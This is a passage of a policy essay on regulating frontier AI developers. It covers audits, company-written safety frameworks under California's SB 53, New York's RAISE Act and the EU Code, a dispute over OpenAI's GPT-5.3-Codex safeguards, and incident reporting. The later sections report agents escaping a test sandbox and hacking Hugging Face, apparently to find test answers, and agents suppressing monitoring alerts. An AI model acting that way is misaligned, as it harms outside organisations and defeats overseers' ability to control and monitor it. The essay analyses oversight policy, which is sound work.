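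A bad audit can also be worse than none if people trust it, because companies could advertise a pass and courts could accept it as proof of care. Guha and colleagues say the independence and accuracy of private audits are notoriously difficult to secure. The failures of American credit rating agencies, which Duflo and colleagues mention, give this view some support. Issuers paid those agencies to rate their investments.

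Lawmakers have often responded to such failures by supervising auditors more closely without changing who hires them. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put the auditors of American public companies under a body that can investigate and fine them. Three former heads of the federal securities regulator supported forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but the Act did not require it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

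The objections about standards are strongest against a law that requires a pass-or-fail result. They are much weaker against rules on who selects the evaluator, who pays and what the evaluator may see, because these rules don't require an agreed test. Under such rules, an evaluator could publish what it examined, what it found and what the company withheld, without certifying that the model is safe.

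## Safety plans that companies write for themselves

An evaluator working inside an AI company needs a standard for judging the company's conduct. For the largest developers, this is usually a safety framework, a document describing the dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Several developers began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to write and follow one, but the law lets them decide most of the content.

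### Why let a company write its own plan

Regulators usually tell companies either what to do or what to achieve. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes a third approach, in which a company must analyse its own risks and write a plan for controlling them.

*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (National Academies, 2018) explains that American pipeline rules use all three approaches. Engineers understand how steel pipes corrode, so the regulator requires a specific electrical protection. They can also calculate safe pressure, so the regulator supplies a formula and lets the designer choose the steel and its thickness. But the risk that a builder or farmer will dig into a pipe depends on where the pipe runs, so each operator has to write its own programme to prevent such damage.

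Coglianese and Lazer find the case for management-based regulation strongest when the regulator can't easily measure the result it wants and companies differ too much, or change too quickly, for one prescribed method to suit them all. Advanced AI meets both conditions. Catastrophes are rare, so a year without one is weak evidence that a developer is careful, and a testing method written into a statute could be out of date within months. The developer also knows far more about its model than a state official does. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) classifies almost all Western AI regulation so far, whether mandatory or voluntary, as management-based.

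The difficulty is that a company may not want to know about its risks if it will have to act on them. Coglianese and Lazer illustrate this with a company that sees a 10% chance that a study of its operations will uncover a change worth $1 million to it. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the company will pay for it if it costs less than that. Now suppose the law forces companies to carry out whatever they find, and there is also a 10% chance that the study will uncover an improvement that benefits only the public and costs the company $2 million. The expected value of the study becomes

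0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

and the company would rather not look. A law that requires companies to act on their plans therefore has to require the planning too, and someone has to check that the planning was serious. Otherwise the company can study its risks superficially or leave the expensive findings out.

Requiring companies only to plan can be enough if good plans save them money. Massachusetts requires factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less, but not to carry out the plan. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. An AI developer has less reason to carry out its plan voluntarily if doing so would delay a profitable model.

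### What planning laws did for factories and fish

Massachusetts was one of 14 states that adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared changes over time at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some covered by these laws and some not. The covered plants reduced their toxic releases by more and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution.

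This is good evidence that compulsory planning can change what companies do. States that pass such laws may also put pressure on factories in other ways, though comparing changes in releases instead of levels removes some of the differences between states. The result is harder to apply to AI because states and plants could measure toxic releases to see whether the plans were working, and most risks from advanced AI can't be measured that way.

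Food safety plans had a less encouraging start. In the 1990s American regulators began requiring food processors to identify each point where food could become contaminated, set a limit there, such as a maximum temperature, and keep records showing that they stayed within it. The Food and Drug Administration could inspect fish processors only once a year, and each inspection covered a single product line. In about half of the inspections that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years into the programme, most fish processors still had plans that didn't meet the agency's requirements.

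More inspectors did not solve the problem in meat and poultry plants, where the Department of Agriculture had staff permanently on site. These staff had traditionally inspected carcasses by sight and smell. They could check whether a plant followed its plan, but most lacked the training in microbiology to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said reviewing every plan in their areas could take up to five more years.

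Coglianese and Lazer also warn that a company's expertise is most valuable for finding hazards an inspector would miss, but these are also the hazards it can omit from its plan with the least risk of being caught. This concern applies even more to AI. The National Academies advise regulators to consider their own ability to enforce rules that require such plans before adopting them.

### What SB 53 requires

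SB 53 calls companies above its compute threshold "frontier developers". The heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

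The developer must cover ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. But the statute doesn't specify the thresholds or the safeguards, so a developer can cover both topics by describing a high threshold and a weak safeguard.

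When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report, which can be part of the longer "system card" that developers often publish anyway. The report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from these documents, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

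The statute prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about how well they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances.

A large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to produce a required document or incident report, or makes a prohibited statement can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for this penalty. It covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer with $400 million in revenue has to publish a transparency report but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't.

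Nobody approves a framework in advance, and the statute sets up no inspections, whereas the fish processors had an inspector visit once a year. California's emergency services office receives incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but it has no duty to check whether a developer follows its plan.

### The company as author of its own standard

A company that writes the standard for judging its conduct can comply by promising very little. Take again a demanding safety plan that costs $5 million to write and follow, or an expected $1.5 million to write and ignore with a 5% chance of a $20 million fine. If the company instead writes a plan that describes only what it already does, it might spend $0.6 million in total and never break the plan. (All these figures are invented.)

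Raising the fine to $200 million would increase the expected cost of ignoring the demanding plan to $10.5 million, but the modest plan would still cost $0.6 million. Stricter enforcement would then make the compliance rate look excellent, but companies would be complying with weaker promises.

Developers also have some reasons to write stronger plans. Rivals, customers and staff can read them, and a developer whose plan is obviously weaker than its competitors' may lose contracts or researchers. Companies also adopted frameworks before any law required them, so they presumably saw some benefit in making promises. But these pressures existed without SB 53, and a company risks more by making a promise that can lead to a fine than one that can't.

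A developer can also change its framework, which it must review every year. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The justification does not need official approval. The wording seems to let a developer weaken a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 5 March and publish the weaker framework on 31 March. Until then, outsiders would be comparing the new model with a framework that no longer applied, although the 5 March transparency report might reveal the change.

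It makes sense to let developers revise their frameworks, because permanent frameworks would commit them to outdated tests and lead them to promise even less. But California could have required developers who weaken a framework to publish the new version before relying on it.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test came about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework bars OpenAI from releasing a model rated "high" until it has put safeguards in place.

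OpenAI did add safeguards against misuse. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and restricted some users' access to its hacking abilities. The dispute was about safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model that works against its developer, for example by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do. A model that is good at hacking could do more damage this way, even if OpenAI used it only internally.

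The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, said the "high" rating had triggered these safeguards too and that OpenAI did not appear to have them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53. OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for extended periods ("long-range autonomy"), and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

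OpenAI had given this interpretation in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and conceded that it "could give the impression that safeguards will be required" for any internal deployment of a model with high cyber capability, however autonomous the model is. OpenAI said its "intended meaning" was that the safeguards are needed when this capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and promised to make that clearer in later versions.

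The system card contains enough detail to apply both readings:

| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | High cyber capability | High cyber capability together with long-range autonomy |
| Did the model qualify? | Yes, OpenAI treated it as high | No, in OpenAI's judgement |
| Were adequate safeguards in place? | Apparently not | Not required |
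| Did OpenAI follow its framework? | Probably not | Yes, if it judged the model's autonomy correctly |

The third row rests on OpenAI's description of its monitoring. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that this couldn't prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguard for internal deployment would have to. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's best remaining defence is that it never established that the model had high capability. It treated the model as having high capability because it couldn't rule this out. But the system card describes the launch as "activating the associated safeguards", which makes it awkward to argue that the rating didn't count.

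Under OpenAI's reading, the question becomes how autonomous the model is, and the evidence on this was mixed. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks that each required a long series of steps, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". An American government institute that tested the model saw it make progress over tens of hours. But the model solved none of a different set of multi-stage attack scenarios run by the security company Irregular. In some of Irregular's other tests, it gave up or asked for hints, despite instructions not to.

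OpenAI also said it had no robust test or firm threshold for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the judgement of its internal experts. The Midas Project argued that these couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI assumed the model had high cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but it concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not measure this reliably. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyber capability, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading. Its expert reviewers may have had good grounds for the distinction, but the published evidence is too thin to show this.

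Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. OpenAI's own account of how the wording could be read gives his view some support. A company that knows what it meant can also easily prevent this kind of dispute by rewriting the sentence before it matters. OpenAI had some warning, since in November 2025 it predicted in the system card for an earlier model, *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, that its models would reach the high cybersecurity threshold "in the near future".

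SB 53's good-faith exception would help OpenAI if someone accused it of making a misleading statement about its compliance, but the law has no such exception for breaking a framework. A court could therefore find that OpenAI honestly misread its own framework and still fine it, though presumably less, since the penalty depends on severity. The harder question is whose interpretation of the framework counts. If a court accepted whatever a company said it had meant, the duty to follow the framework would require almost nothing.

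The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. In July 2026, the month OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard. This suggests that the dispute had left the meaning of the commitment unsettled for at least five months, though it doesn't show that OpenAI broke its framework in February.

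### New York's law and the European Code

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. The act addresses two weaknesses in the Californian law by raising the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations and creating an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. But $3 million is still at most 0.6% of a year's revenue for any company the act covers. The office could matter more if its staff can read a framework critically, as the experience with meat inspectors suggests.

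The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI specifies more of the plan's content. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies and others, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter names risks that every signatory has to assess, including loss of control and help with cyberattacks. Signatories must send the Commission their framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk. The Commission can therefore read unpublished material, whereas California generally sees the published framework.

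OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

Meta still has to comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the Code. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets its legal duties, and can expect more questions. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

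| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a safety plan compulsory? | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers | Only for those that sign the safety chapter |
| Who decides most of its content? | The developer | The developer | The developer, within more detailed requirements |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None under the Code, but up to 3% of turnover or €15 million under the AI Act |
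| Who enforces it? | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission, through the AI Act |

The European arrangement is the strongest of the three on paper. But the Commission gained the power to fine these developers so recently that there has been little time to see how it treats a signatory that breaks its plan.

### Promises with no law behind them

Before these laws, governments relied on voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Nine more companies joined later.

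*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that made the commitments on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so they can't show how many companies broke their commitments. A company might guard its model weights carefully without saying so, and security is one area where it could have a decent reason not to disclose what it does. The study found the same problem that researchers had found with New York's hiring audits, where outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had failed to act or had acted without publishing evidence. The White House commitments didn't require anyone to publish that evidence.

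The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in September 2026, is also voluntary, but SB 53 could make some of its promises indirectly enforceable. If a large developer copied the promises into its safety framework, breaking them could lead to a fine. A frontier developer that falsely claimed to be keeping them might also violate the ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. A developer can reduce both risks by leaving the accord out of its framework and saying little about it.

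### The case for making promises binding

California's legislature stated in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The law was meant to make this voluntary practice mandatory. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Gavin Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, and supporters saw it as a first step.

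Critics think SB 53 was a very small step. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that a company could comply with it if it "basically just adopt[ed] a voluntary safety plan" of its choice and was honest about it. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* objects that companies write the standards they are graded against, and that these standards are largely inadequate.

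The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports both sides. It shows how much a company gains from interpreting a framework it wrote itself. But the Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published that framework and a detailed account of the model, and SB 53 now requires large developers to publish both. Before 2026, OpenAI could have answered that it was free to change a voluntary policy, but it now has to argue that it complied, and a court can rule that it did not.

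The published record can also help legislatures write better rules. If most developers promise the same safeguard, a legislature can reasonably require it of all of them, so that no company could quietly drop it. Once engineers knew how to prevent corrosion in pipelines, regulators set rules for it instead of leaving it to each operator's plan. Protecting model weights from theft may be a good place to start, because the methods come from ordinary computer security and an inspector could check many of them without determining how dangerous the model is.

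## Incident reports that depend on the company noticing and telling

A government can learn from a safety plan what a developer expects to go wrong, but it usually learns what actually went wrong from incident reports, which the developer also writes. California's SB 53 has required these reports since January 2026. Six months later, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and attacked another company, and the law apparently did not require OpenAI to report it.

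### Four steps from event to response

The company has to detect the event, judge that the law requires a report, and send the report on time. The authority then has to act on it.

Suppose a company has 100 events in a year that it ought to report. Its monitoring catches 60 of them. Its lawyers wrongly decide that 30 of those fall outside the law, and its staff report the other 30, 6 of them late. The authority follows up half of the 24 timely reports, so 12 of the 100 events lead to any response. (These numbers are invented.)

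The authority knows about 30 events, the same number it would know about if the company had only had 30 and had reported them all. People outside the authority know even less, especially if the reports are confidential. To them, it looks as if no accident happened, whether the company missed the event, its lawyers dismissed it, the company hid it, or an official filed the report away unread.

The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of safety. If this company improved its monitoring and caught 90 events instead of 60, it would send 45 reports instead of 30. Anyone who ranked companies by number of reports would conclude that this one had become more dangerous.

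### What California and the EU require

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of incident count. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The second is loss of control over a model and the third is tampering with or stealing a model's weights, each of which counts only if it causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour.

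Commentators disagree about what is on the list. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) omits deception and describes the definition as a high bar. *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* (Jacobs) includes deception but omits the conditions attached to it.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. Large developers must also send the emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The office keeps both the incident reports and the summaries confidential, but from 2027 it must publish anonymised information about incidents each year.

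Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report a "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority. The term covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. This duty will have little effect until the high-risk rules begin in December 2027. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have to report serious incidents to the European Commission "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets deadlines in days for its signatories.

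| Event | SB 53 | AI Act, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most reportable incidents | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Death | 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No separate deadline | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | No separate deadline | 5 days |

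All of these periods start when the company learns of the incident or of its own system's part in it, so a company that learns of neither has no reporting deadline.

### When reporting is cheaper than hiding

A company that reports its own violation gives up the chance that nobody will ever find it. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), showed how an authority can make this worthwhile. If a company hides a violation, it faces the expected penalty, p × F. If the sanction for a violation that it reports is S, a company that considers only money will report when

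S ≤ p × F

Suppose the fine for a hidden violation is $10 million and the company has a 10% chance of paying it. Hiding the violation then costs $1 million on average, so the company reports it if the fine after reporting is $1 million or slightly less, but keeps quiet if that fine is also $10 million.

This discount doesn't have to encourage violations. A company thinking about breaking the rule expects to lose about $1 million either way, so the rule deters it as much as before, and the authority no longer has to investigate companies that have come forward. But the authority can set the discount too high. If a reported violation cost only $200,000, companies would still report, but breaking the rule would cost them a fifth as much as before.

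Under SB 53, an accident isn't necessarily a violation, and the fine is for failing to report it. A developer may still lose contracts or face lawsuits if it reports. Call this cost K. If it hides the incident and somebody finds out, it pays the fine F and suffers a loss L, which may be larger than K because customers dislike a cover-up. It will report if

K ≤ p × (F + L)

The table uses invented figures and sets L at $8 million.

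| Cost of reporting (K) | Fine for hiding (F) | Chance of discovery that makes reporting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1 million | 56% |
| $5 million | $10 million | 28% |
| $5 million | $50 million | 9% |
| $0.5 million | $1 million | 6% |

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million. In this example, cutting the cost of reporting to a tenth does more to encourage reporting than multiplying the fine by fifty. This is a good argument for keeping reports confidential, even though the public then can't check them.

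Kaplow and Shavell assume that the violator knows what it did, but an AI developer may not. A reporting duty can even discourage it from finding out, since monitoring costs money and may uncover something the developer would have to report.

### Denmark's air traffic controllers

In Danish aviation, for example, leniency and reporting rose together. Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers seldom reported that two aircraft had come too close, partly because they could be punished for their own part in it. That year Denmark passed a law that made their reports confidential and protected them from penalties for most of the mistakes they reported, though not for gross negligence. The law also made failing to report an offence. In the terms used above, the law lowered S and K and raised F.

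Denmark's air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Danish airspace had presumably not become that much more dangerous in a year, so most of the increase must have come from events that controllers would previously have kept to themselves, or that nobody had asked them to report.

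The comparison has no control group, and the law changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from leniency. Controllers are also individuals who mainly fear losing their jobs or licences. An AI developer has to worry about customers, investors and possible plaintiffs, and a regulator's promise of leniency wouldn't bind any of them. But confidential reporting reduces those worries too, and the size of the Danish increase suggests that an authority can miss many events when reporting is risky.

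### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them. It ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the models off the open internet. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

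California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. If this is right, OpenAI failed at the first of the four steps, and Hugging Face made up for it. A victim with weaker security might not have noticed the attack, and then neither company would have known there was anything to report.

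The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. Ignoring signs would be a failure of judgement, which is a much worse accusation than failing to detect them. California had been investigating for about two months but did not specify in this allegation which had happened. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

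The state alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit, according to the account of the complaint in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public had heard about roughly a third of them at most. The larger figure counts losses of control, which were not necessarily successful attacks. Some may have been minor, but the state alleges that OpenAI refused to provide the details needed to tell. Outside researchers had also found fewer than 80, according to NPR.

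Better detection doesn't guarantee a quick response. California alleges that on 20 September, after tightening its security, OpenAI noticed within minutes that another agent had left its sandbox, but the training run continued for two more hours before a person stepped in.

No court has ruled on any of these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He called the company's work since July, including the detailed technical and independent reports it has published, "extensive and transparent" (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI also says it notified the affected organisations (The Vanguard, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*).

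OpenAI has a point about its rivals, since Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have safer models, or it may monitor them less. But other companies' incidents don't answer the allegation that OpenAI told the public its tests were under strict control when they were not.

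### Why SB 53 did not require a report

The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is easy to confirm for most of the definition. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody has reported a death or an injury, and nobody has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion.

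Deception is harder to rule out. Agents that leave a sandbox have got around their developer's controls, though not necessarily by deceiving anyone. KQED says SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, but would still have to show that the episode revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

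A later discovery seems closer to the definition. In October, according to the Associated Press's account of the state's complaint, OpenAI reported finding that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this deceptively, outside a test designed to elicit it, OpenAI would have had to make the first decision about whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. Normally only the company and the state would know whether it had sent a report.

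The European rules might have required OpenAI to report the attack. The company signed the Code of Practice, and an attack by its models on another company resembles the serious cybersecurity breaches that signatories must report within five days. But the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and OpenAI has said that the attack came primarily from an internal research model. Unreleased models like this one may be the most likely to escape from a test.

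### Why California used older laws

California cites its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute on the title page of its complaint, but not SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, and the state can use it to sue over a breach of another statute. California also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, an allegation that might overlap with SB 53's duty to follow a published safety framework. Press accounts of the complaint mention no claim that OpenAI missed a deadline for an incident report, and such a claim would be hard to reconcile with the state's earlier view that the attack fell below the threshold.

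The older laws let California sue without proving that anyone died or got hurt. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unfair and fraudulent business practices as well as unlawful ones (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*), so the state can challenge both OpenAI's testing and what the company told the public about it. A public nuisance harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from OpenAI's unsafe tests outweighs the tests' social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

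The remedies also differ. SB 53 relies on fines, while in this case the state wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe only $400,000. They could owe far more if a court counted violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements or people misled. Even so, the court order probably matters more to the state than the penalties.

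These laws are a poor substitute for a reporting duty. They apply after the event and don't specify which incidents a developer should report, to whom or how quickly. California also filed its case four months after the attack, which the victim, Hugging Face, had made public within days. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, the state might have had no case to bring.

### Changing what triggers a report

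In August OpenAI itself called for California to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The simplest reform would be to require reports of near misses. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). If the new definition requires a report only when an escape is "serious" or raises catastrophic risk, developers' lawyers will keep deciding which escapes qualify. A more factual trigger, such as a model using an outside computer without permission, would be easier to check. It would also bring in many trivial reports, so the emergency services office would need staff who can pick out the important ones.

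A lower threshold would not catch events that nobody notices. To catch more of them, California could require developers to monitor their models during training and evaluation. Failing to monitor would then itself be a violation, and developers that invested in monitoring would no longer be at a disadvantage against those that didn't. The state would also have to decide when a company has "discovered" an incident. If an automated alert counts, the 15 days would begin even if no employee read it.

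California would also have to decide how to treat a developer that admits to incidents. The state put OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents in its complaint, and other developers may conclude that keeping an accurate count is risky. California can reasonably reply that OpenAI gave the number to investigators, not in a prompt voluntary report, and that the state is also suing over what OpenAI allegedly withheld. A statute could reduce penalties for incidents that a developer reports promptly and in full, and raise them for incidents that it hides. Hugging Face, or any other victim, could still sue for the damage.

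## National and state authorities that must carry out the law

If California required developers to report every escape from a test environment, officials would still have to read the reports and act on them. A legislature can assign that job to an office, but it can't guarantee that the office will have enough staff or be willing to do it. The EU depends even more on other governments, because its 27 member states each choose, fund and staff the authorities that enforce most of the AI Act.

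### Why officials enforce some rules and neglect others

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. They usually have more cases than they can handle properly, and their rules don't settle every case. To cope, they ration their time, follow simple routines and favour cases they can finish. Lipsky argued that these habits effectively become the policy, whatever the statute requires.

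An AI inspector could easily end up in this position. In an invented example, an authority has ten inspectors who each work 220 days a year. Testing a product such as the university admissions software takes 40 days, while checking its paperwork takes two. The authority can then test 55 products or check the paperwork of 1,100. If its ministry judges it by the number of inspections, it will mostly check paperwork, and companies that comply only on paper will pass.

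In *Selective Policy Implementation in Rural China* (1999), Kevin O'Brien and Lianjiang Li found that local officials there enforced unpopular policies, such as birth limits and tax collection, but often neglected popular ones, such as village elections and limits on fees. They attributed much of this selectivity, which heavy caseloads don't explain, to how superiors evaluated the officials. Superiors could count births and tax revenue, but they couldn't easily measure whether an election had been fair, and villagers had little influence over an official's career.

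The European Commission has much less power over member states than a Chinese county has over its townships, since it can't promote or dismiss a national inspector. But it has a similar measurement problem, because it can easily see whether a state has named an authority but not whether the authority's staff can evaluate AI. A state that wants to avoid trouble with the Commission therefore has more reason to name an authority than to equip it.

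Some authorities also have a second job that may conflict with enforcement. Germany's Federal Network Agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, became the country's main AI supervisor in July 2026 under a law on both market surveillance and promoting innovation. PCtipp's *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt die KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* reports that the agency plans to offer companies a place to test new systems under supervision, a help desk, and an online tool for a first estimate of a product's risk class. The agency's president, Klaus Müller, called it an "enabler" for the AI industry.

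This help may improve compliance among companies that don't understand the rules. But the agency may hesitate to fine a start-up whose product it helped develop, especially if the company followed its advice.

Local economic interests can have the same effect. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country risks losing that investment if it enforces the law strictly, while many of the people enforcement would protect live elsewhere in the EU. The AI Act requires national authorities to be independent, but Ireland initially made its Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment the main contact for enforcement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act's implementation, reported in June 2026 that Ireland planned to transfer this role to a new National AI Office.

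### Who enforces what in the EU

National authorities enforce most rules on AI systems, meaning finished products such as the admissions software. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office also supervises two kinds of finished products: those that a developer builds on its own model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

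| What the rules cover | Main enforcer |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, such as social scoring | National authorities for most systems |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | National authorities for most systems |
| High-risk uses, such as university admissions | National authorities for most systems, from December 2027 |
| General-purpose models | AI Office |
| A developer's products built on its own general-purpose model | AI Office |
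| AI used by EU institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor |

Each EU member state must name at least one market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that assess certain high-risk products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls this a hybrid model and notes researchers' concern that enforcement could be uneven because so much of it is still national.

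Market surveillance authorities check products, impose fines and take complaints from the public, so a state without an authority has nobody to do these jobs. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls the public's complaints an essential contribution to enforcement.

These vacancies matter even though the high-risk duties have been postponed, because the Act has prohibited certain practices since February 2025 and its rules on chatbots and deepfakes began to apply in August 2026.

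### Counting the authorities

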